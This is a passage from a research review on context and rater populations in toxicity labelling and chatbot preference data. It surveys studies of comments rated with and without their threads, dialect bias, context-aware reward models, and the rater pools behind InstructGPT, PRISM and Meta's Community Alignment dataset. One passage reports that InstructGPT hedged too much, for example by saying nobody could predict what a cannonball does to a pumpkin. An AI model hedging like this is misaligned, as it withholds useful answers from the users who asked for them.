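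Madureira and Schlangen (2024) argue in *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* that people who label conversations are nearly always overhearers, who can only guess what the participants understood. In their small pilot study, three people read records of a game in which one player tells another how to rebuild a picture. At each of 90 moments, the readers decided whether they would have asked for clarification. The original players had asked at half of these moments, while the three readers wanted to ask at between 36% and 85%. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.10 among the readers and fell to 0.02 when the original players' decisions were added. The difference is slight, and people in the same position might also differ about when to ask a question, so the disagreement can't all be attributed to overhearing.

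People taking part in a conversation miss things too. In the experiments reported in *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?* (Galantucci and Roberts, 2014), between 27% and 42% of people didn't notice that the researchers had crossed their conversation with someone else's.

### Sarcasm by email

The studies of overhearing test whether people can identify an object, but tone matters more for judging offence. *Egocentrism over e-mail* (Kruger, Epley and colleagues, 2005) tested how well people recognise tone in writing. Students sent each other serious and sarcastic statements, and the recipients judged which were which. In one experiment, recipients were right 84% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In another, with different statements, they were right 56% of the time by email and 73% by voice. The senders had expected about 78% either way.

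The gap between 84% and 56% suggests that the result depends a lot on the sentences. In a passage quoted by Discover magazine, the researchers warned against concluding that people are bad at conveying sarcasm by email. Their main finding was that senders are overconfident. Senders seem to "hear" their own tone in the text and forget that the reader can't. In a related experiment described in The Psychologist, people who had just watched a performance of a joke were more likely to overestimate how funny it would be in an email.

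For written comments, this evidence only partly supports the argument against context-free rating. An email has no tone of voice, so a rater who can't hear one is no worse off than the recipient. Knowing the sender might help the recipient, but according to NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*, misunderstandings were also common between people who knew each other. If a friend and a stranger both take a joke as an insult, the stranger's rating may correctly predict the friend's reaction even though it misdescribes what the author meant.

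### A threat and a work of art

In *Watts v. United States* (1969), the US Supreme Court had to decide what a spoken sentence meant. At a rally in Washington in 1966, 18-year-old Robert Watts told a small discussion group that he wouldn't report for his army medical examination. If the army ever made him carry a rifle, he said, "the first man I want to get in my sights is L.B.J." (President Lyndon B. Johnson). An army investigator heard him. A jury convicted Watts of threatening the president, and an appeals court upheld the conviction.

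The Supreme Court reversed it, calling the remark political hyperbole. The judges cited the political debate where it was made, the "if" in the sentence, and the listeners' laughter. A rater shown only the sentence would have seen the "if" but not the debate or the laughter.

Context doesn't always settle what act a speaker performed, though, because people with the same information can disagree. The jury knew where Watts had spoken and still decided that he had made a threat.

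A similar complication arose in the "Wampum belt" case, decided by Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's moderation decisions. In August 2021, an Indigenous artist in North America posted a picture on Facebook of a belt woven from shells. The belt was titled "Kill the Indian / Save the Man", an allusion to a 19th-century slogan for stripping Indigenous children of their culture in boarding schools. In the post, the artist said the belt was about reports of unmarked graves at one such school in Kamloops, Canada, and was meant to raise awareness.

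Meta's automated system flagged the post as possible hate speech. A human reviewer removed it, and a second reviewer rejected the artist's appeal. Meta called the removal a mistake and restored the post only after the Board selected the case. The Board ruled that the post was counter speech, meaning speech that repeats or refers to hateful language to oppose it.

The first three words of the title, read alone, look like an incitement to murder. The artist's explanation was in the same post, but having that context on the screen wasn't enough to prevent the reviewers' mistake. Perhaps they were working too fast or took a rule about forbidden phrases too literally. People had viewed the post more than 4,000 times by the time Meta removed it, and nobody had reported it, so its ordinary readers may have understood it better than the reviewers did.

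### How much do the words settle by themselves?

The second premise of the argument is too strong if it means that context can turn any sentence into any act. "You're a worthless idiot and everybody hates you" is almost always an insult when one person writes it to another. Close friends might say it as a joke, but the joke works only because the words are normally insulting. Languages also have conventional ways to show which act a speaker is performing, including word order, punctuation and phrases such as "I promise" and "I'm warning you".

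Corvi and colleagues rely on such conventions. They treat harms to social groups as perlocutionary effects, which fits the first premise, but they identify the acts that cause those harms mainly by their wording. One of their examples of a demeaning act is the sentence "Obviously bisexuals are messed up". A rater hardly needs the rest of the thread to recognise it as demeaning, unless the author was quoting somebody.

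Most details of a situation don't affect what act a sentence performs. Arai and Ren observe that "Can you pass the salt?" is a request whether people are eating indoors or outdoors. A rater needs to know only the features of the context that would change the act, and many sentences have few realistic alternative readings. Because people usually use words in their ordinary way, a default context is often a good guess.

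How good a sentence is depends on what the rater knows. In one experiment described by Clark and Bangerter, a student on the Stanford campus showed people a photograph of Ronald Reagan, who was then president, and his budget director, David Stockman. When the student asked "You know who this man is, don't you?", 80% of people answered that it was Reagan and the rest asked which man he meant. When he asked "Do you have any idea at all who this man is?", nobody said Reagan, 20% said Stockman, and the rest asked for clarification.

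People worked out which man the speaker meant from a slight difference in wording and from what they expected everyone at Stanford to know. A rater who had never heard of Reagan would not have had that clue. Similarly, a rater may not know the football result or the forum's running joke that a comment relies on.

Even philosophers can miss how people will understand a sentence in a real conversation. *Presequences and indirection* criticises speech act theory for neglecting where in a conversation a sentence comes. Someone who reads "Do you know who's going to that meeting?" on its own will probably notice two readings: a question about what the hearer knows, and an indirect request for the names. In the family conversation that the paper analyses, a boy thought his mother was asking this because she had news to tell, so he replied "Who?", but she didn't know and really had been asking. As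 the addressee, the boy had context that a rater lacks, and he still needed another line of conversation to understand her.

### Slurs in quotation marks

Slurs are the strongest counterexample to the first premise. Many people find certain racial slurs offensive even in a quotation, so newspapers often replace most of the letters with dashes when quoting them. The use–mention distinction seems to wrongly imply that a quoted slur is inoffensive, because the reporter isn't insulting anyone with it.

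In *Slurring Words* (2013), the philosophers Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore argue that slurs offend because they are prohibited words, not because of anything special in their meaning. They hold that quoting a slur breaks the prohibition just as using it does. If they are right, at least some of the offence comes from the word itself, and a rater who sees the word without context still sees the cause of that offence.

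Critics reply that a prohibition doesn't explain why people wanted to ban the word. The natural answer is that speakers had long used it to degrade people, which means the original wrong was an act. The prohibition also has exceptions. Members of a group sometimes use a slur among themselves to show solidarity, and few people object when one appears in a court transcript. A rater has to know who is speaking, and where, to tell whether an exception applies. Anderson and Lepore's theory therefore gives a reason to pay attention to particular words, but it doesn't make context irrelevant, and it doesn't apply to a comment like "Keep the hell out".

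### When the reader is a stranger too

Another problem with the argument is that the right reaction to measure is often that of somebody who doesn't know the context. People come across comments through search results, screenshots and reposts, and many never look at the earlier conversation. If a newspaper wants to know whether a comment will put off visitors who glance at the page, the reaction of a stranger who assumes a default context is close to what it needs. Somebody who sees "Keep the hell out" in a screenshot may well feel unwelcome, even though the author was only naming a film.

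Raters are still an imperfect stand-in for such visitors, who at least know which website they are on and can scroll up. The purpose of the rating matters as well. To decide whether to move a comment further down the page, a moderator might reasonably ask how it strikes passers-by. To decide whether to ban its author, the moderator needs to know what the author did, as the court did with Watts. (Whether people's reactions can settle what counts as offensive is a separate question.)

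This defence works less well for chatbots. A chatbot's reply is normally read only by the person who asked for it, and they know why they asked. A rater who compares replies to somebody else's prompt is an overhearer. The person who typed "Pretend you are a postgresql server" presumably knew whether they wanted a description or a command prompt, but the raters in the study by Zhang and colleagues had to guess.

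In PRISM and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, users judge replies to their own questions, so they know what they wanted and why. But a standard reward model trained on their choices still receives only the prompt and the replies, without the reasons for those choices.

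## How much does context change the ratings?

Raters can misjudge a comment like "Keep the hell out" when they see it alone. To measure how often this happens, researchers have had people rate the same comments with and without the preceding conversation.

### Comments with and without the thread

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, took 250 random comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. One group of raters saw each comment alone, and another group also saw the previous comment and the title of the discussion. Three people in each group judged whether each comment was toxic, and the researchers rounded their average to a yes or a no. With context, four comments (1.6%) changed from toxic to non-toxic and nine (3.6%) changed the other way.

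The comment "interpreted in what manner? Flaming gays? Or Burn a gay?" looked toxic only when read on its own. It was a reply to an editor who had wondered how people might interpret a flame on top of a gay pride emblem.

The paper calls the overall increase in toxicity statistically significant, but nine changes against four is weak evidence about the direction. If context were equally likely to make a comment look better or worse, a split at least this uneven would occur about 27% of the time. Better evidence comes from a larger sample, in which raters called 0.6% of 10,000 comments toxic without context and 1.5% of another 10,000 toxic with it.

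Xenos and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, made a similar comparison with 10,000 comments from news sites. Ten people had already rated each comment alone, and five new raters judged it with the previous comment visible. The share of raters who found the comment toxic stayed the same for 66.1% of comments, fell for 24.3% and rose for 9.6%. When the researchers turned these shares into yes-or-no labels, the label changed for 5.3% of comments, almost exactly the rate on Wikipedia.

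The largest changes went both ways. When raters saw "oh Chuckie you are such a tattle tale" alone, 37% found it toxic, but 80% did when they saw that it answered "Oh Don you are soooo predictable", perhaps because the two comments together look like a feud. Another comment, which asked somebody whether they were revealing their "innate bigotry and racism", fell from 70% to zero when raters saw the remark about foreigners that had provoked it. Xenos and colleagues describe the general fall in scores as consistent with the Wikipedia study, although toxicity ratings rose in that study.

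Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, found a much bigger effect on Twitter. They recovered the preceding thread for 8,018 tweets from an existing dataset. Three people judged each tweet after reading the thread, and about three months later workers from the same pool judged the tweets alone. Raters called 18% of the tweets abusive when they saw them alone and 10% in context. For example, "I'm fucking hanging up now" was a joking reply to somebody who had just drafted an angry opening line for their next call, but on its own it sounds like the end of a furious phone call.

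### Why do the results differ?

The three experiments varied in almost every part of their design:

| | Pavlopoulos and colleagues | Xenos and colleagues | Menini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 250 from Wikipedia | 10,000 from news sites | 8,018 from Twitter |
| Context | Previous comment and title | Previous comment | All earlier tweets still online |
| Raters | Two separate groups | Ten earlier raters, five new ones | Same pool, three months apart |
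| Main direction | More toxic | Less toxic | Less abusive |

The amount of context is an obvious suspect. Menini and colleagues point out that raters called fewer tweets abusive when the thread was longer. But the tweets from long threads looked milder even on their own:

| Earlier tweets in the thread | Abusive when shown alone | Abusive in context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 12% |
| 2 to 5 | 18% | 10% |
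| 6 or more | 14% | 6% |

The drop is about eight percentage points in every row. In the longest threads, this is a larger fraction of the suspect tweets, so the extra tweets may have helped a little. But most of the effect appears with a single earlier tweet.

Raters also don't always read the context they are given. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed more of the discussion, raters tended to ignore it. The researchers therefore showed only the previous comment and asked whether it was less toxic, more toxic or as toxic as the comment being rated. This question gave raters a reason to read the previous comment, but it may also have made them look for toxicity, which could partly explain why ratings on Wikipedia went up.

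Context can raise the share of comments rated toxic in one dataset and lower it in another, even if it works the same way in both, because the result depends on how many comments look toxic alone. On Wikipedia, 11 comments looked toxic alone, and 4 of them (36%) looked harmless in context. Another 239 looked harmless alone, and 9 of them (4%) looked toxic in context. Toxicity rose overall because so many comments looked harmless to begin with. Among the tweets, 18% looked abusive alone. At the Wikipedia rates, almost 7% of all tweets would change from abusive to harmless and about 3% would change the other way, so the abusive share would fall to about 15%. These rates come from a handful of Wikipedia comments and don't predict the full fall to 10%, but they show that the two studies conflict less than they seem to.

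The tweets were also an unusual sample, because many tweets in the original dataset, which was some years old, had disappeared. Fewer than 40% of its abusive tweets were still online, compared with 55% of the rest. If Twitter or the people who posted them had removed the most vicious ones, friendly swearing would make up more of what was left. Raters who saw tweets alone relied heavily on swear words. The correlation between swearing and an "abusive" label was 0.77 for these raters, and it fell to 0.39 when raters could read the thread.

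A graded score picks up changes that a yes-or-no label misses, such as a fall from four objectors in ten to none. It also picks up more chance variation, particularly when the panels differ in size, as they did in the study by Xenos and colleagues. If each rater has a 2% chance of objecting to a harmless comment, with or without context, a panel of ten will include at least one objector 18% of the time and a panel of five 10%. If the smaller panel rates second, the score will fall for about 17% of these comments and rise for about 9%, even though the context has no effect.

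Panel size can't fully explain the result, because it would produce at most two falls for every rise, and the actual ratio was 2.5 to 1. But the researchers hired the second panel separately and later, so the rest could come from differences between the raters as well as from the context. The Twitter experiment controlled for this better by using the same pool of workers. In the ModelCitizens study, context didn't change the overall share of toxic verdicts.

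### Telling raters about the speaker

Some words that sound rude to one group of English speakers are ordinary grammar to another. In African American English, "I saw his ass yesterday" can simply mean "I saw him yesterday". Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) report in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that Perspective gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%.

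The researchers tested whether raters would judge such language differently if they knew where it came from. They collected five ratings for each of 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with different workers in each. Some raters saw only the tweet. Others also saw its likely dialect, which a statistical model had inferred from its words, and a third set received instructions to think about the author's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English:

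| What raters had to consider | Could offend anyone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the differences from the first row are statistically significant except the one between 26.9% and 23.2%.

Nobody in this experiment saw any more of the conversation. The previous comment shows a rater what a remark refers to and answers, while facts about the speaker can help show what that person normally means by the words. A rater confused by "Keep the hell out" needs to see the question about the film, and learning the author's dialect wouldn't help. For "I saw his ass yesterday", the rater needs to know the dialect, and the previous comment wouldn't help. A dataset that includes the whole thread could therefore still lack the information about the speaker that a rater needs.

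It's less clear whether the new ratings were more accurate. Some raters may have realised that they had mistaken a dialect for rudeness, while others may have softened their answers because they didn't want to seem prejudiced. Sap and colleagues raise the second possibility, and three quarters of their raters were white. To separate these explanations, researchers could put the same dialect label on tweets in other kinds of English. If ratings of those tweets fell as much, raters would be responding to the label rather than understanding the words better.

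### The same advice for different users

With chatbots, the missing context is often about the reader. An answer to "Is coffee good for you?" that praises the antioxidants in coffee may be fine for most people but bad for someone with high blood pressure.

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tested how much facts about the user change safety ratings. They wrote questions about health and personal finance based on real Reddit posts, and collected answers from the chatbots GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People who had worked in healthcare or financial advice invented users with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable user might be in debt, isolated and chronically ill. An AI model then scored every answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), both for a generic user and for each invented one.

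The answers scored about 5 ("safe") for a generic user. The same answers scored 5 to 6 for users with low vulnerability and about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for those with high vulnerability. For users with medium vulnerability, the score fell by about a point on health questions and hardly changed on financial ones.

Real users often mention something about themselves, so the researchers also added one, three or five facts about the user to each question and collected new answers. One version used the facts that professionals considered most relevant to safety, and another used those that regular chatbot users thought they would be most likely to mention. The two lists shared an average of 4.5 of their top five facts for health and 3.75 for finance. With up to five facts, the score for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score from a judge that didn't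 see the profile.

The size of these gaps depends on the AI judge, which the researchers didn't check against human experts. An AI judge given a list of a user's debts and illnesses may mark any answer down, however careful it is. The users were also hypothetical. Each question got only one answer, whereas a good adviser could ask about income or medication before recommending anything.

There is some evidence that AI judges react to context more strongly than people do. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, compared pairs of chatbots on questions that left out something important about the user. An AI model invented the missing details in the form of follow-up questions and answers, such as "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes". The judges then chose between the same two replies with or without these details. The table shows by how many percentage points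 the first chatbot won more often than the second, with a minus sign where it won less often:

| Pair of chatbots | AI judges, no context | AI judges, context | People, no context | People, context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | −14 | +8 | −9 | −10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 0 | −10 | +21 | +9 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | +16 | −6 | −15 | −13 |

Context reversed the AI judges' ranking in two pairs and broke a near tie in the third. The human judges' favourites stayed the same. But people judged only 100 questions per pair, so each of their figures has a margin of error of roughly 20 points, and the study could easily have missed a real shift.

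Context also made judges agree more often. The increase was 8 to 11 percentage points for the AI judges and 3 to 5 for people, which was not statistically significant. Some disagreement about replies may therefore come from judges imagining different users, but these results suggest that most of it doesn't.

### Giving a reward model the context

A standard reward model takes only the prompt and the reply as input. The obvious fix is to add the context, so that the same reply can get different scores for different users.

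At the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues presented *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, which divides the task in two. The model first has to know or guess the context, then judge which reply is better in that context. The paper proves that the total error is never more than the sum of the errors from these two steps:

total error ≤ |Δ(c) − Δ̂(c)| + |Δ̂(c) − Δ̂(g)|

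Here Δ(c) is the true gap in value between two replies in the real context c, Δ̂(c) is the model's estimate of that gap, and Δ̂(g) is its estimate based on g, its guess at the context.

Suppose someone asks why the sky is blue, and one reply starts with a torch while the other explains the physics of light. The torch reply rates 2 points higher than the physics reply for a five-year-old, but 1 point lower for a physics student. If a model predicts both differences correctly but misclassifies the child as the student, it will estimate −1 instead of 2. The first term is zero and the second is 3, so the whole error comes from the misclassification.

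To test the second step alone, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in which changing the context changes which of two replies is better. In one, the user wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One reply discusses vitamin C and the other discusses restaurant profits, and which is better depends on whether the essay is for a nutrition class or a business competition. Without context, every model picked the better reply about half the time, as the design guaranteed. With a short criterion in the input, an ordinary reward model with 7 billion parameters reached 87%, and a version trained on similar examples reached 98.5%.

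But models didn't always use the context. In another test, when the researchers told them to prefer bad replies, one small version of Llama 3 still chose the reply that people would normally consider better 87% of the time. The specially trained model did so only 29% of the time on the same dataset.

The improvement was much smaller on real choices between chatbot replies. The specially trained model predicted 77.2% of people's choices without context and 78.1% with a context that GPT-4 had guessed from the prompt and the two replies. It reached 90.9% when GPT-4 had also seen which reply the person chose. The invented context could give away the answer, which is close to cheating, but the result suggests that guessing the context is harder than using it.

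Giving a model only the relevant facts about a user can help more than giving it a long description. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models profiles with about 200 statements of a person's values, taken from the World Values Survey, and four preferences about writing style. The best model chose the reply that suited the profile 42% of the time with no profile, about 75% with the full profile, and over 99% with only the relevant facts.

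The 99% figure is high partly because the researchers kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly when given the relevant facts. The drop to 75% with the full profile is more informative, since that profile contained the same facts among many others. When one reply fit a person's values and the other fit their taste in style, models tended to choose the one that fit their taste in style.

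Both sets of examples are synthetic, and the models are weaker than the best ones of late 2026. Researchers are still studying the problem, though. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test that reverses the preferences in a user's history, leaves the new replies unchanged, and counts how often the model reverses its choice, as it should.

### Are the rare cases the important ones?

In two of the three experiments on online comments, about 95% of comments kept the same label whether or not raters saw the context, which is a serious argument for rating comments without it. Pavlopoulos and colleagues also trained several toxicity classifiers with and without the previous comment, and including it didn't clearly help. A developer with a fixed budget might reasonably spend it on labelling more comments rather than on showing raters the context.

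But most comments are harmless whether or not anyone sees the thread, and a moderator's difficulty lies with the others. The full results for the 250 Wikipedia comments look less reassuring:

| | Toxic in context | Not toxic in context |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic when shown alone | 7 | 4 |
| Not toxic when shown alone | 9 | 230 |

If the labels with context are correct, a moderator who relied on the labels without context would be right about 237 comments (95%), compared with 234 for one who never removed anything. The moderator using those labels would remove 11 comments, four of them mistakenly, and miss nine of the 16 toxic ones. With only three raters per group, some of the differences between the two sets of labels are surely due to chance.

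Chance is a less likely explanation for the results on Twitter. Random changes of mind would have left the share of tweets rated abusive roughly the same, but the number fell from 1,472 to 800 when raters saw the thread. At least 672 of the original 1,472 (about 46%) must therefore have lost the label.

People who read whole threads carefully also report needing the context. The Contextual Abuse Dataset contains about 25,000 comments from 16 Reddit forums known for abuse, and trained annotators read the preceding discussion before labelling each one. *Graphically Speaking* (Nouri, Cointet and Clavel, 2025) reports that the annotators marked context as critical in a third of the abusive cases. One such comment was just "No u", at the end of a chain of replies that began with a homophobic insult. These forums contain far more abuse than most, so the proportion could be quite different on an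 ordinary website.

Averages can also hide a classifier's failures. Xenos and colleagues found that Perspective's errors were larger on comments whose scores changed more with context. Adding the previous comment to Perspective's input clearly reduced the error on comments whose scores had changed by 0.2 or more, but there were too few of these for the improvement to show in the average over all 10,000 comments.

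When a test leaves out context, a model can score well by learning the wrong skill. Menini and colleagues trained BERT, a language model widely used at the time, on each set of labels and measured its accuracy with F1, which accounts for both false alarms and missed abuse and has a maximum of 1. It reached 0.89 on the labels from raters who saw tweets alone, and at most 0.77 on the labels from raters who saw the thread, even though the model could then read the thread too. The first task is easier because swear words predict its labels so well. A high score on that task mostly means that the model has learned to react as a rater without context would.

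The same arithmetic applies to advice. If a tenth of users are highly vulnerable and the chatbot's answers score 3 for them and 5 for everybody else, the average is 4.8, which looks fine. How much this matters depends on how the developer uses the score. A forum that uses it to choose comments for a moderator to check in the thread can tolerate many mistakes caused by missing context, although it will still miss insults that look polite on their own. A website that deletes comments automatically can tolerate fewer, because no moderator checks the thread first.

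### What context costs

The simplest drawback of showing context is the extra reading time. In the news comments that Xenos and colleagues used, the average comment was 57 words long and the comment before it averaged 69, so showing one earlier comment more than doubles the reading. Researchers also need to check that raters have read the context, and a fair comparison needs separate groups of raters with and without it. Pavlopoulos and colleagues could get only 19 and 23 raters for their two groups on the 250 comments, and the work went so slowly that they didn't require separate groups for the larger dataset.

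Even projects designed around context have to limit it. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) labelled Reddit comments in six languages with the conversation visible. They considered it impractical to have people read dozens of comments for each label, so they cut discussions into chains of about five. AI raters can easily read longer threads. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) tests AI raters with and without the previous comment.

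Raters could also look at the thread only when it is likely to matter. Xenos and colleagues trained a model to predict, from a comment alone, how much the previous comment would change its rating. Of the 250 comments the model picked out, 40% were sensitive to context, compared with 17% of 250 random ones. Checking the thread selectively would save a lot of reading, but a comment such as "Great argument!" may give little sign that it is a sarcastic reply to an insult.

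Giving raters context about real people also reduces those people's privacy. The profiles in *Safe for Whom?* described imaginary people using 14 personal characteristics, including income and debt. Testing a chatbot's advice to real users in the same way would mean collecting such facts and showing them to a rater or another company's AI model. Kempermann and colleagues suggest that volunteers could donate their conversations, but warn that volunteers may not be representative. The people whom bad advice could harm most may also have the most reason to keep their circumstances private.

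Guessing the facts avoids asking for them, but the guess can be wrong and may be intrusive. Sap and colleagues used dialect as a rough sign of race, and they note that many African Americans don't always write in African American English and that some people who aren't African American do. A platform that inferred race this way from every comment would assign a race to its users without their knowledge.

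Finally, raters who know who is speaking may judge the person instead of the comment. In the dialect experiment, this information made raters more lenient, but raters who disliked a group could use it to be harsher. Two people might then get different scores for the same sentence because of their race. That difference can be justified, as when a member of a group uses a reclaimed slur, but it can also be discrimination, and no one can tell which from the score alone.

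Hiding the speaker doesn't make the scores neutral either. When Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on a widely used set of tweets labeled by raters without this context, it wrongly flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English.

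## Which population do the raters represent?

Even raters with all the context they need can produce a misleading score if they react differently from the people the score is supposed to describe. Perspective predicts whether a comment would make "someone" leave a discussion, but its labels came from whoever took the rating job.

It helps to separate four groups of people:

1. The target population is everyone whose reactions the score should describe, such as all adults in France who use a certain chatbot.
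2. The reachable population is everyone the developer could recruit, perhaps people in France with an account on a website for paid online tasks.
3. The participants are the people who accept the work.
4. The retained raters are the participants whose labels are still in the dataset after quality checks.

The developer has labels only from the fourth group and usually wants to know about the first.

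### How the pool narrows

Developers can't reach people who aren't on the website where they recruit raters or who don't speak the language of the instructions. Others see the job and turn it down because they are busy, the pay is too low, or they don't want to read abuse. That last reason could bias toxicity ratings directly, since the people who accept may be the ones who mind abuse least.

Some quality checks remove only raters who aren't reading. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Meta used for the Community Alignment dataset. The prompt might ask for a school science essay, and only one of the four replies is an essay. A rater's values couldn't explain choosing one of the others, which are about a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke.

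Checks for agreement are riskier. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI chose contractors for InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. OpenAI's researchers labelled some texts as sensitive or not, and favoured candidates who agreed with them, with a soft cut-off of 75%. Suppose such a test has 20 texts, including six jokes about religion that the researchers labelled as not sensitive. A devout candidate who labels all six as sensitive but agrees about everything else scores 14 out of 20, or 70%. This candidate has made no mistake but probably won't be hired, in which case the finished dataset won't include their view of such jokes.

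OpenAI used the test to find people who would notice harm to many different groups. The test doesn't seem to have made the team more uniform. Contractors who passed it agreed with one another 73% of the time, compared with 77% for contractors from the same suppliers who hadn't taken it.

Even a check for consistency can change the result, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent raters were also more lenient.

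Even when no raters are excluded, instructions can replace their own reactions with the developer's. For InstructGPT's final tests, contractors had to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness in most cases, so a contractor who preferred a more helpful but less truthful or more harmful reply was usually supposed to rank it lower. OpenAI also told contractors to reward replies that admitted uncertainty, and the researchers suspect that this is partly why the model hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it began its answer with a statement that nobody could predict the result accurately.

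Giving raters such instructions makes sense, since a rater may not know that a fluent medical answer is wrong. But the resulting labels measure how well a reply follows a policy, and recruiting a more representative group of raters wouldn't make the labels measure what people like.

### The early pools

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance website Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Nineteen of them answered a voluntary survey about their backgrounds. Three quarters of the respondents were under 35. Just over half described themselves as Southeast Asian and about a third as White, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each. Most comparisons had only one rater.

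The researchers tested whether the reward model had merely learned these people's quirks. They divided the contractors into five groups, trained models on four and predicted the choices of the fifth. The models were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for contractors whose choices were in the training data. This small drop suggests that the models would predict a new contractor's choices almost as well, but it doesn't show how well they would predict the choices of someone neither supplier would have recruited.

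According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic instead drew its first raters from experienced US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. About 20 of them produced roughly 80% of the data. Anthropic judged these workers by how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the chatbot were, and kept working with the ones it liked best. It largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

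Selecting workers for good writing avoids dropping people for disagreeing with Anthropic's researchers, but it probably favours the well educated. The workers made the same choice as the researchers only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Anthropic's tests for harmful behaviour show how far such a pool can differ from the public. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes 324 American workers who tried to get harmful responses from a chatbot. Of these workers, 79% were White, close to the census figure of 75.8%, but 66% had a college degree, compared with 32.9% of the population. About 50 workers wrote about 80% of the attacks, so these percentages don't show who produced most of the data.

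Other projects were similarly concentrated. For *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI system that answered questions by browsing the web, five of 56 contractors supplied about half the data. If each of the five did a tenth of the work and the other 51 shared the rest equally, the dataset would be about as varied as one from 18 people who all did the same amount. (This is the usual way to convert unequal shares into an equivalent number of equal ones: square each share, add up the squares, and divide 1 by the total.)

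### PRISM

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) set out to recruit a much wider range of people. They found 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, through the research website Prolific and paid them £9 an hour. To stop the countries with the most Prolific workers from dominating the sample, they ran separate studies in 33 countries and limited the number of places in each. The British and American samples roughly matched the census for age, ethnicity and gender.

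Participants talked to chatbots about subjects they chose and rated the replies from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidelines on what a good reply was. They also answered questions about their backgrounds and values, so other researchers can link each rating to a detailed profile. The pool still had a larger share of White, Western and educated people than the world population, and everyone in it spoke English.

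The choice of participants changed which of the 21 chatbots ranked highest. Llama-7b fell seven places when the ranking used only ratings from people in Asia, and Mistral-7b rose seven places when it used only ratings from people in Africa. Some of this movement may be chance, because even random samples of 100 people gave quite different rankings. People also discussed different topics, and a chatbot that did well on controversial subjects could do badly on recipes.

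Kirk and colleagues then simulated a small group choosing one chatbot for everybody. They drew groups of 10 to 100 Americans, let each group pick the chatbot it rated highest, and calculated how much the whole American sample liked that chatbot. Larger groups tended to pick chatbots that the whole sample liked more. Groups of 100 men made worse choices for the whole sample than mixed groups of 100.

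Groups of 100 White participants appeared to do better than representative groups of 100 on average across the whole sample, but they did worse for participants who weren't White. A developer who checked its pool of raters using only the average would have concluded that the all-White pool was an improvement.

No group could have pleased everyone. When the most popular chatbot appeared alongside three others, Americans preferred it only 45% of the time.

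### Community Alignment

Meta's Community Alignment dataset is larger, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Meta also described its raters in more detail than leading AI companies usually do. It collected the data in two waves in 2025 through an outside supplier, which paid raters $28 to $90 an hour depending on their country and education. The dataset is for public research, though, so its raters aren't necessarily the people whose choices train Meta's own products.

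The instructions were nearly the opposite of InstructGPT's. Raters were instructed, under the heading "Personal Opinion Only", to ignore what "the company or others might value". Each person completed ten practice tasks before starting. Meta removed more than 350 people during the project for failing several checks, including the attention tests and reviews of the reasons they gave for their choices.

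Zhang and colleagues are frank about who was missing. Meta gave the supplier targets for age, gender, education and ethnicity, but the final pool missed them by a wide margin:

- People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call, and many finished late or not at all.
- In India, 69% of the raters were men and 74% were under 35.
- Everyone needed some English, even to rate replies in Hindi or Italian, because the instructions were in English and reviewers had to be able to read the explanations.

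Meta ran the second wave to find more people from the missing groups. It then picked 2,215 raters whose age, gender and ethnicity roughly matched the targets in each country. This selection didn't correct for education. In the United States, about 77% of raters had completed at least a post-secondary course, both in the full pool and among those selected.

Meta's targets for its raters combined two populations. It wanted the raters to resemble users of generative AI in each country, but it had no figures for those users' ethnicity, so it used the census or the nearest substitute.

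A separate survey for the same paper used nationally representative samples of 3,000 people in each of the five countries. Participants chose between replies to everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel plans. In one set, some replies expressed traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, and others expressed more secular ones. In a second set, some replies emphasized economic and physical security and others self-expression. People's choices varied widely within every country but differed little between countries.

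The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. Nearly all the English answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of people's preferences. That figure probably overstates the mismatch, because the main analysis left out every case where someone chose the ordinary reply from Meta's Llama model, which removed much of the evidence that people like the usual answers.

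The models' similar answers create another problem for developers, because raters can choose only from the replies they are shown. When a model wrote four replies in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included a reply that expressed traditional values. When the researchers asked for four replies that "represent diverse values", 60% of the sets did.

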